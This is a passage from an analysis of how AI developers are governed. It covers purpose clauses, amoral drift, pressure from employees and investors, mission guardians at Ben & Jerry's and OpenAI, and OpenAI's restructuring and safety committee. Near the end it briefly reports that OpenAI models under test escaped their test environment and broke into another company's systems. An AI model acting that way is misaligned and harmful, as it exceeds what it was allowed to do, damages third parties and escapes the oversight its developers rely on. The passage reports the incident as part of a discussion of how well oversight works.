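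Lawsuits can reveal much more than these reports. *Musk v. Altman* made public Brockman's private notes and the terms of Microsoft's investments, some of which had been known only from rumors and press reports. According to the January order, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The second limit was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. An OpenAI representative put the for-profit arm's overall profit cap at more than $250 billion. The public learned these details because a judge let the case continue, though Musk eventually lost.

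### Dropping the purpose

Owners who dislike a purpose clause may be able to remove it, which is often easier than defending a lawsuit. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes Delaware's original rules, which required the approval of 90% of each class of shares to become a PBC but only two-thirds to stop being one. A majority is now enough for either change, unless the charter requires more.

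| Form | How it can become an ordinary company | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | Majority of the outstanding voting shares, after the board proposes it | None |
| Benefit corporation under the model act | Usually two-thirds of each class of shares | None |
| Vermont L3C | Automatically an ordinary LLC if it fails a test; conversion to a corporation needs members' approval | None, unless the operating agreement requires it |
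| California charity | Conversion into a business corporation | Attorney General's written consent |

Of the entities in this table, only the charity needs a public official's permission. In Delaware, section 363 also forbids a nonprofit nonstock corporation from merging with a PBC, so a charity that controls an AI developer organized as a PBC cannot merge into it. The charity's directors could still sell its shares in the developer or give up its special rights, so an attorney general would need to watch for those transactions too.

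xAI's history shows how quietly a company can leave. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation whose stated purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its performance and a public report.

xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 9, 2024, after little more than a year, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. About three months later, Musk filed his federal lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI does not appear to have given a public reason for the change, so it is unclear whether it wanted to avoid the reporting rules, satisfy investors or simplify its structure. The timing weakens Musk's public case for mission-driven AI companies, but it does not affect whether OpenAI broke a promise to him.

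No court had to approve xAI's decision, and most people learned of it more than a year later. A founder who wants a purpose clause to last therefore needs a strict rule for removing it and a requirement that the company notify someone outside it before any vote on removal.

### Reviewing how boards decide

On the day of the *Musk v. Altman* verdict, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued in Fortune that AI safety should not depend on having the right billionaire in charge. Companies already write most of the rules for their own AI systems, he wrote, and the law should make them do it properly. Under what he calls a "social business judgment standard", courts would examine how a company made its safety decisions and would not have to decide which models are safe.

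He would require companies to write safety policies through a structured and transparent process, with expert advice, named decision-makers and recorded reasons. Senior officers would be accountable when a model became capable enough to trigger extra precautions. Companies would also audit whether they had followed their policies and report the results to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act on them.

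If directors first learned from a newspaper that their new model had failed its safety test, a court applying this standard could ask who should have told them and why nobody did. A judge without AI expertise can answer those questions, but would find it much harder to decide whether a release benefits humanity. The records would also help a court distinguish an honest mistake from a decision to ignore the danger for money.

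But a board could follow the process by hiring respected experts, reading their warnings and recording its reasons, and still recklessly release the model. An essay in Lawfare warned that benefit corporations can use the public interest as a pretext. Gadinis's standard would catch a board that never looked at the evidence, but would do much less about one that understood the evidence and released the model for the revenue.

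He might answer that a written policy gives the court a more definite rule to enforce. If the policy forbids releasing a model that fails a certain test and the board releases one anyway, an audit would show that the board broke its own rule. But the board could weaken the rule before the launch, and a careful company would record its reasons for that too.

He also does not say in the article who would bring these cases. A better standard of review helps only if a case reaches a judge, and at a Delaware PBC, normally only a stockholder could bring one. Unless lawmakers also widened standing, investors who profit from an early release would still decide whether any court examines it.

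## Where commercial pressure comes from and who can overrule it

Investors can usually change how a company behaves without going to court, by selling their shares to someone with different plans or refusing to put in more money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under this kind of market pressure. The paper explained how drift can happen even when most shareholders want the company to behave well.

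### Why caring shareholders sell to a harmful bidder

Suppose an AI developer listed on the stock market tests its models thoroughly, and its shares are worth $100 each. If it dropped the tests, it would earn more and the shares would be worth $150. A bidder that cares only about money offers $130 for every share and announces that, after winning a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110 a share.

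A shareholder with five shares dislikes this plan, but she does better by selling whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, she has received $650 for shares she can buy back for $500. If it succeeds, she gets $650 by selling and only $550 by holding out.

A shareholder's conscience barely affects her decision to sell. In Hart and Zingales's model, people take harm into account only when they feel responsible for it. Suppose she would feel $10,000 worth of guilt if her sale handed the company to the bidder. With so many other shareholders, the chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so her expected guilt is worth only 10 cents. She sells because she would gain $100.

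The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder gets the company for $20 a share less than it will be worth without the tests. Most of them might have voted against dropping the tests, because in Hart and Zingales's account a shareholder votes as if her vote will decide the outcome. A board that expects such a bid has a reason to drop the tests itself.

Nobody has a financial incentive to buy a careless company and introduce thorough testing. If the company's shares sell for $150 but would be worth only $100 with thorough testing, a buyer who introduced it would lose $50 a share. Every investor who supported the change would prefer someone else to take that loss.

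Hart and Zingales acknowledged that this kind of takeover no longer happened in the United States. Delaware court rulings had made it hard to pay holdouts much less than other shareholders, and poison pills in effect forced a bidder to win a vote first. They thought some drift remained because directors and fund managers wrongly believed that the law required them to maximize the share price. The shareholders in their model also have a limited kind of conscience. If they asked themselves what would happen if everyone sold, they would turn down many harmful bids.

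### Staff and suppliers who own shares

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in early 2025, so a hostile bidder did not have many small shareholders to win over. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published that year, argues that the two companies had protected themselves against the wrong people. It says the main pressure comes from "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers that own a valuable stake in the company and provide work or services essential to it.

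Startups save cash by paying in shares, which changes what the recipients want. An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to avoid a reckless launch, because she could lose her job if it failed and would gain little if it succeeded. The same is roughly true of a supplier who is owed cash. If they are paid in shares, both stand to gain a lot from success. AI engineers also have less to fear from failure than most employees, because other developers are eager to hire them.

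OpenAI's staff sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. At those valuations, a $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million, before any dilution.

Superstakeholders also have more leverage than an ordinary investor. Engineers can leave, and a cloud company can stop providing the computing power a developer needs to train and run its models. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was reportedly in cloud computing credits, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days.

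The chapter calls its explanation of that episode speculative. Employees may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have trusted Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Employees could also use their leverage for safety rather than profit. For example, engineers who thought a model was unsafe could threaten to leave unless the company delayed it, although such a threat would cost them more if their shares were worth more.

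### The next funding round

Weiss argues that control over money, computing power or technical knowledge gives people influence that a company's formal structure does not show. Startups usually raise money in stages, and investors can reconsider at each one. Suppose a developer has enough cash for nine months and its directors want to spend six of them fixing a model. Investors can stop this without removing anyone, by saying they will not invest again until the model is on sale.

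Even directors who care only about the public might give in to investors, because a bankrupt developer cannot make AI safer. OpenAI's investors used this leverage against its profit cap, and Fried and Reiter name the Japanese investment group SoftBank as one of them.

### Competitors without the same limits

Hart and Zingales found that competition does not always make a careful company less careful. Suppose a careful company spends $80 to provide a service and a careless one spends $60. If customers pay $100, being careful costs the owners $20 in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $70, a careless company earns only $10, and a careful one would close rather than sell at a loss. The owners now give up only $10 by refusing to be careless, so they should find it easier to refuse.

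Refusing to cut safety spending would now mean closing the company, so managers and staff who want to keep their jobs may persuade the owners to cut it. Closing may also do the public little good if a careless rival takes over all the customers. Hart and Zingales left open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway.

Fried and Reiter are more pessimistic. They expect developers without guardians to rush into any profitable business that a more careful developer gives up, so they think guardians at one or two companies would achieve little. They point out that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause dangerous development. According to a report they cite, it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

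This argument is strongest when the danger comes from an ability that every leading developer is about to have, and weaker when it comes from a fault in one company's model. If that model would give hospitals wrong drug doses, delaying it protects patients even if a rival sells the hospitals a sound model in the meantime.

### What each device can reach

A purpose clause, a profit limit and control rights affect these sources of pressure in different ways.

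| Source of pressure | Purpose clause | Profit limit | Control rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover bid | Gives directors a reason to resist | Reduces the bidder's gain if it also binds new owners | Can stop a bidder from replacing the directors |
| Staff with shares | No direct effect | Reduces their gain if it covers their shares and is low enough | Cannot make them stay |
| Cloud suppliers with shares | No direct effect | Covers their shares, but not their sales to the developer | Cannot make them keep supplying it |
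| Next funding round | Warns investors, but cannot make them pay | Makes money harder to raise | Protects directors' seats, but not the company's cash |
| Competitors | Lets directors accept lost sales | No effect on rivals | No effect on rivals |

Control rights work best against people whose power comes from votes and do much less against people who can withhold something the company needs. Only a profit limit changes how much a risky release benefits staff and suppliers.

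OpenAI's profit cap may have constrained Microsoft more than *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* assumed. The chapter applied a cap of 100 times to Microsoft's $13 billion investment, allowing it to receive up to $1.3 trillion. Terms disclosed in *Musk v. Altman* initially limited Microsoft to $80 billion on $11 billion of that money.

The chapter suggests tying staff pay to safety. A developer could promise staff shares to be delivered in three years, then give them more if it met its safety goals or fewer if there were accidents. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, so the chapter favors having someone outside the company do it. It also cites research showing that executives almost always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, which suggests that companies set those targets too low. Some dangers might also appear only long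 after the three years were over.

Another proposal is to pay staff in cash, using money from low-interest loans that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose a developer borrows $500 million through loans that would convert into 10% of the company. If it then abandoned its mission, every existing owner would lose a tenth of their stake, including the employees who might otherwise have pushed for the change. According to the chapter, few investors would be likely to buy such debt. The contract would also have to define what counts as abandoning the mission, or the company could gradually weaken its safety rules without triggering the conversion.

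### Guardians who do too little or too much

Mission guardians are meant to resist investors who would sacrifice the mission for more profit. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, because they still depend on investors for money and on the founders and staff to run the company. Weiss adds that they may not know enough. A company can release an unsafe model because its managers wanted the revenue or because nobody noticed the fault. An outside trustee with no shares is less tempted by the money, but is also less likely than the company's engineers to notice the fault.

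Fried and Reiter accept this criticism, but they worry about guardians who do too much, since investors cannot dismiss them for bad judgment. Hart and Zingales had noticed a similar problem with boards that choose their own successors. These boards work fairly well at charitable foundations, which mainly decide who gets money, but at a business they can keep incompetent managers in place.

In Fried and Reiter's view, if guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement may have worked as intended. It has clearly failed if the guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

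The paper identifies three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with the investors' interests. It finds problems at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. At OpenAI, it points to the failed dismissal of Altman, after which several safety-minded researchers left, but its most detailed evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's.

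### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. An independent board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

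For about 20 years the two sides kept their disagreements private. The board said it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. The directors considered suing Unilever at times but did not do so until 2022.

The open conflict began over sales in Israel and the territories it occupies. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there under license since the late 1980s. Activists had pressed the board for years to end sales in the occupied territories. In July 2021 the company announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

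The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The Unilever-appointed chief executive had added this statement against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. Under Israeli law, the company could not refuse to sell in the territories while still selling in the rest of the country.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger, whose license was going to expire, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the local business and the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

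The board sued Unilever the following month. Under a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy from Palestinian almond farmers, and in 2023 the two sides set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. They soon disagreed about carrying out the settlement, and the board sued again in November 2024. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit.

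Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left, although Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair. The former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes, and their lawsuit was still pending when Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026.

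### What Ben & Jerry's does and does not prove

The decision about Israel fits the paper's thesis well. The directors wanted to stop the sales there, but their decision ended up making them permanent. They misjudged their power, since Unilever controlled operations and could make a deal with Zinger.

The damage to Unilever's investors is harder to measure. The paper reports that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period in July 2021, but the company also published disappointing results that month. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but press coverage also linked his departure to a failed deal involving the drugmaker GSK. The boycott probably contributed to Unilever's troubles, but it is unlikely to account for all of them. (Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes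 in the paper.)

The directors did achieve some things. By their account of the Waterbury factory, they protected local jobs for years, and the 2022 settlement won money for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter see that money as a sign that the directors were using their power to extract payments for favored groups. Whether the money counts as progress depends on what the mission was. The founding documents focused on matters such as sustainable farming and philanthropy, and described the mission as "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside it. If they are right, a narrower and more enforceable mission might have prevented the conflict without taking away the directors' independence.

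The outcome also raises doubts about how well the 2000 agreement protected the guardians. Investors could not vote them out, but a new owner emptied the board by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that the change may be unlawful, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. Founders who want guardians to last would need to prevent the owner from changing the rules on who may serve.

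### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Independent bodies have controlled large companies for decades without a comparable crisis. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and its trustees choose their own successors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk.

Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure investors in OpenAI, because the missions are so different. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to a school. If they appointed directors who gave up profit for other causes, they would fail the school as well as the investors. The Danish foundation aims to give the company a stable base and to support medical research and other good causes. Keeping control of the board largely achieves the first aim, and the others require steady income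 from the company.

A foundation responsible for making AI benefit humanity may have to stop its company from selling a profitable product. At Hershey, a cautious board and a greedy one might disagree about how to make money, but neither has a mission that requires it to make less. The paper also sets aside Patagonia and the German engineering group Bosch, in their case because they have no outside investors to harm.

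These distinctions make sense, but they leave very few companies to study. They also suggest reducing conflict by giving the guardian shares, so that it gains when the investors do. A guardian that needs dividends for its charitable work would be less likely to harm investors without good reason. But it would also have a financial reason to approve a release that it ought to block.

### How far the argument applies to AI

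Fried and Reiter use the two failures to show that guardians can go wrong, and two cases are enough to show that. They do not claim that guardians always fail, and three companies are too few to estimate how often they do. Even the result at Ben & Jerry's is mixed, because its directors went about two decades without an open conflict.

Investors in a company with guardians may also have agreed to the harm in advance. OpenAI told its early investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". If a board then gave up profit for safety, investors would bear a loss they had been warned about. This is why the claim that guardians damaged their own mission matters so much. The evidence for it is fairly clear at Ben & Jerry's but weaker at OpenAI, where Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well have been rendered less safe". They also allow that the directors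 may have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety.

The possible benefits are much larger in AI than in ice cream. In the earlier example, a six-month delay costs an AI developer $2 billion in profit, while an accident would cost the company $5 billion and the public $50 billion. Suppose a guardian delays ten safe models by mistake and one that would certainly have caused such an accident. The 11 delays cost investors $22 billion and prevent $55 billion in damage. The investors end up $17 billion worse off and may well call the guardian a failure, even though the delays spared the public $50 billion in damage.

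No decision about ice cream offers a benefit on that scale. But although the guardian in this example stops the one dangerous model, it might instead delay ten safe models and approve the dangerous one. A mistaken delay could hurt the public by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. Higher stakes strengthen the case for someone who can stop a release, but they also make that person's competence more important.

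Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, especially as governments struggle to regulate such a fast-changing technology. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's strong form of guardianship is good for society. They conclude more firmly that few companies will choose it voluntarily, and that regulators therefore should not rely on it.

### Letting investors remove the guardians

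An investor override lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians or end their powers without their consent. Anthropic's trust is subject to one. Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" and think it makes a company much less likely to have a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

The case for an override holds even if investors rarely use it. Guardians who know they can lose their positions have a reason to explain their decisions and avoid needless fights. Investors get some protection against guardians who prove incompetent or pursue unrelated political aims, so they may be more willing to put in money. Fried and Reiter expect that if humanity were really in danger, most investors would not want to remove the people trying to protect it. Those who did might still hold back for fear of public anger or government action.

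That reasoning works for an obvious catastrophe, but most safety decisions involve uncertain evidence. In the earlier example of a 10% accident risk, waiting would cost stockholders $1.5 billion on average and save the public $5 billion. Investors who understood the risk could still want to release the model, because most of the damage would fall on other people. A guardian who expected them to use the override might approve the release to keep the job. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes guardians less likely to do too much but more likely to do too little.

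Whether shareholders can override the guardians depends on the size of the required majority and on who owns the shares. Suppose an override needs 80% of the votes and people loyal to the mission own 30 of the company's 100 shares, which is enough to block it. If the company then sells 60 new shares to other investors, the loyal group owns 30 out of 160, or just under 19%, and can no longer protect the guardians. Raising money can therefore weaken the protection without any change to the rule. Employees who own shares could vote either way, depending on whether they care more about the mission or the value of their stock.

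Founders could reduce the harm to the mission by making an override slow. If a vote to remove the guardians took effect only after a year, investors could still remove bad guardians, but they could not use the vote to force the release of a particular model next month. Founders could also require the company to publish the guardians' reasons before the vote, so that staff, customers and officials had time to react. A delay would not help if the company ran out of money before it ended.

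An override is at least a vote, and Hart and Zingales considered votes better than takeovers for finding out what shareholders want. The woman with five shares might sell to a harmful bidder and still vote to keep the guardians. But their argument assumes that the voters are ordinary people with consciences, or funds that follow those people's wishes. Venture capital funds and technology companies hold many of the votes at a private AI developer, and they usually invest to earn a return or gain a commercial advantage.

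## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its safety committee

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had unusually strong control for a company with outside investors. Nobody outside the board could vote directors out, investors could not override their decisions, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive without outside approval.

### The powers of the nonprofit board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware in 2015. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit kept authority over how the whole business was managed. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, could fire the chief executive and would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's investment did not buy it a seat on the nonprofit's board, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* points out.

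The board's power did not depend on owning much of the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a review by the campaigners behind the Not For Private Gain open letter, cites 2023 press reports that put the nonprofit's stake at about 2%.

The nonprofit had also become very small. Its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The directors had legal authority over a large company, but almost no organization of their own to rely on if its employees refused to cooperate.

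### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Three of the board's six members at the time were executives: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned the same day. The board said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples.

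Investors and employees had no vote on the decision, but they pressed the directors to reverse it. Some investors considered suing the directors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Even Sutskever signed it. Many of these employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares at risk.

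According to the letter, the directors had told managers that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible position for a charity that exists to benefit humanity rather than to keep a business alive. But closing OpenAI would have achieved little if its staff had moved to Microsoft, where they could have built similar models outside the nonprofit's authority.

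Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. Theorists of amoral drift often cite the episode because staff, investors and a supplier had replaced most of the directors responsible for protecting the mission, although they had no vote on the board.

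The directors' reasons remain in dispute. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had lost trust in Altman and acted within its discretion, but his conduct did not require his removal. According to the same summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

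Toner gave a different account in a podcast interview that May. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that she and other directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor responded by citing the conclusions of the WilmerHale review. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

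Both accounts could be largely true. The directors may have believed that they could not oversee safety if the chief executive misled them, even if they had no particular dangerous product in mind. They were not deciding whether to release a product, so the episode is weak evidence on whether guardians will stop an unsafe release. It is better evidence that guardians need staff support as well as legal power. The directors had not prepared the staff for their decision, and their refusal to explain it gave employees little reason to side with them.

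### The plan to end nonprofit control

The new board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including Altman (OpenAI, 2024), who was therefore helping to review safety decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the board gave it authority to delay a release.

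That same month, news emerged that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The company published its plan in December 2024. A new PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over AI models than any other minority shareholder.

Former employees, law professors and charities campaigned against the plan. In April 2025 OpenAI appointed a commission of prominent advisers for the nonprofit, including the labor leader Dolores Huerta. Fortune (2025) suggested that OpenAI did this partly for philanthropy and partly because it needed support for a plan that would weaken the nonprofit.

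Two state attorneys general had more influence than the campaigners because OpenAI was still a charity and they could go to court over its assets. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and completed the restructuring on October 28.

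The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three arrangements.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
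| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the return caps | Reportedly about 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The business, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. They particularly regretted the nonprofit's weaker control over AGI sales. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Now the business can sell AGI like any other product unless the nonprofit objects on safety or security grounds.

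### Who chooses the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through special shares called Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds those shares, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or amend its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N rights.

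These powers are separate from the Foundation's 26% economic stake. According to Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026), Microsoft held roughly 27% after the restructuring, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Ordinary shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If every share has one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation hold 74% of the votes, and about 90% of those votes would be needed to remove a director without the Foundation's support. Microsoft could block a removal by siding with the Foundation. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. On paper, this is strong protection against the kind of investor override that worries defenders of guardians.

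The larger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to serve the mission when acting for the Foundation, but in most of their work for the company they had to balance it against stockholders' interests. They also had the power to appoint and remove themselves.

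Under the memorandum, the safety committee's chair may not join the company's board. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. These terms do not give independent directors a majority on the Foundation's board.

### The mission-only clause and the power to halt a release

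OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when dealing with "safety and security issues". The same rule applies to everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the company's board cannot abolish it. A contract between the two organizations must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release, even if a model meets all the company's risk thresholds. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as the directors, including anything they receive about safety.

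In the earlier example of the failed test, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $2 billion cost of waiting. If they decided to release the model anyway, Kolter's committee could stop them, a power that no purpose clause or profit limit gives anyone.

How often the mission-only rule applies depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. It has also kept private the contract with the committee and a September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering matters such as lobbying, where an AI developer might oppose a safety law because complying would be expensive.

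The committee is not fully independent of the company. Only its chair must stay off the company's board. In late 2025 the committee had four part-time members, and all but the chair served on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. A nonprofit's board can normally change the membership of its committees, so directors with duties to the company could replace members they considered too cautious. The memorandum requires advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not mention changes to its membership.

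In 2023 OpenAI told the IRS that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its next filing left out "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety without an explicit reference to it. The change may matter less than he suggests, because the memorandum relies on the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not in its tax filings. The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that discusses safety.

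In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start helping it. This promise is harder to enforce because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

### Notice, reports and Delaware's terms

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a new mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement gives the state time to sue but no automatic veto, and it does not cover model releases.

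Senior managers of the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is stricter than Delaware's reporting rule for PBCs.

Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. Jennings also required the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases and at least two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. California's terms also include the promise to keep both headquarters in the state.

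Neither OpenAI nor California can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. The memorandum sets no fine for a missing report or an ignored safety concern, so an attorney general would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken a term and then ask for a suitable order. The public is still in a better position than it is with an ordinary PBC.

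### The committee's record

The best evidence of what the committee does came from the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, which Musk lost because he had sued too late. In May 2026 Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review at many other times, and this had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

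His testimony shows that the committee's power is real, since OpenAI waited when someone with no seat on the company's board asked it to. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's wait for missing test results would be much weaker evidence of that power than a three-month delay that let a competitor launch first. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything that would cost the company much money.

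In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. The safety committee's power is clearest over releases, but this harm happened before any release decision. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, but it can use that authority only if someone tells it about a problem in time. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but has not said whether the committee knew of earlier warning signs.

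### What the critics found

Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with the terms that September. It found that the company was complying with several, including those on the location of its headquarters and the Foundation's right to appoint directors. It rated others "presumed compliant" because no public information contradicted OpenAI. It rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, arguing that the July incident and others raised doubts about whether OpenAI was putting safety first. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the directors' reasons, so this last rating is only a suspicion.

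The assessment found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His description omits the nonprofit's power to oversee the company, which the attorneys general had worked hardest to preserve.

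Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that includes, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the board could have demanded them, and the shortage may reflect how the directors see their job more than any refusal by the company.

The Foundation has also been slow to spend its money. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That was about 0.5% of the value of its main asset, its stake in OpenAI, which was worth close to $200 billion by September. A private foundation would generally have to spend about 5% a year.

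The critics' other major complaint concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions on when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 the company published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU rules. For example, the new framework says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside evaluators. The new framework also mostly concerns models that customers use, while the older one includes those used only inside the company.

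The second document did not replace the first, so OpenAI has not formally dropped the stricter commitments in the first. But OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the second, narrower document, and the critics doubt that it will take the voluntary commitments in the first as seriously.

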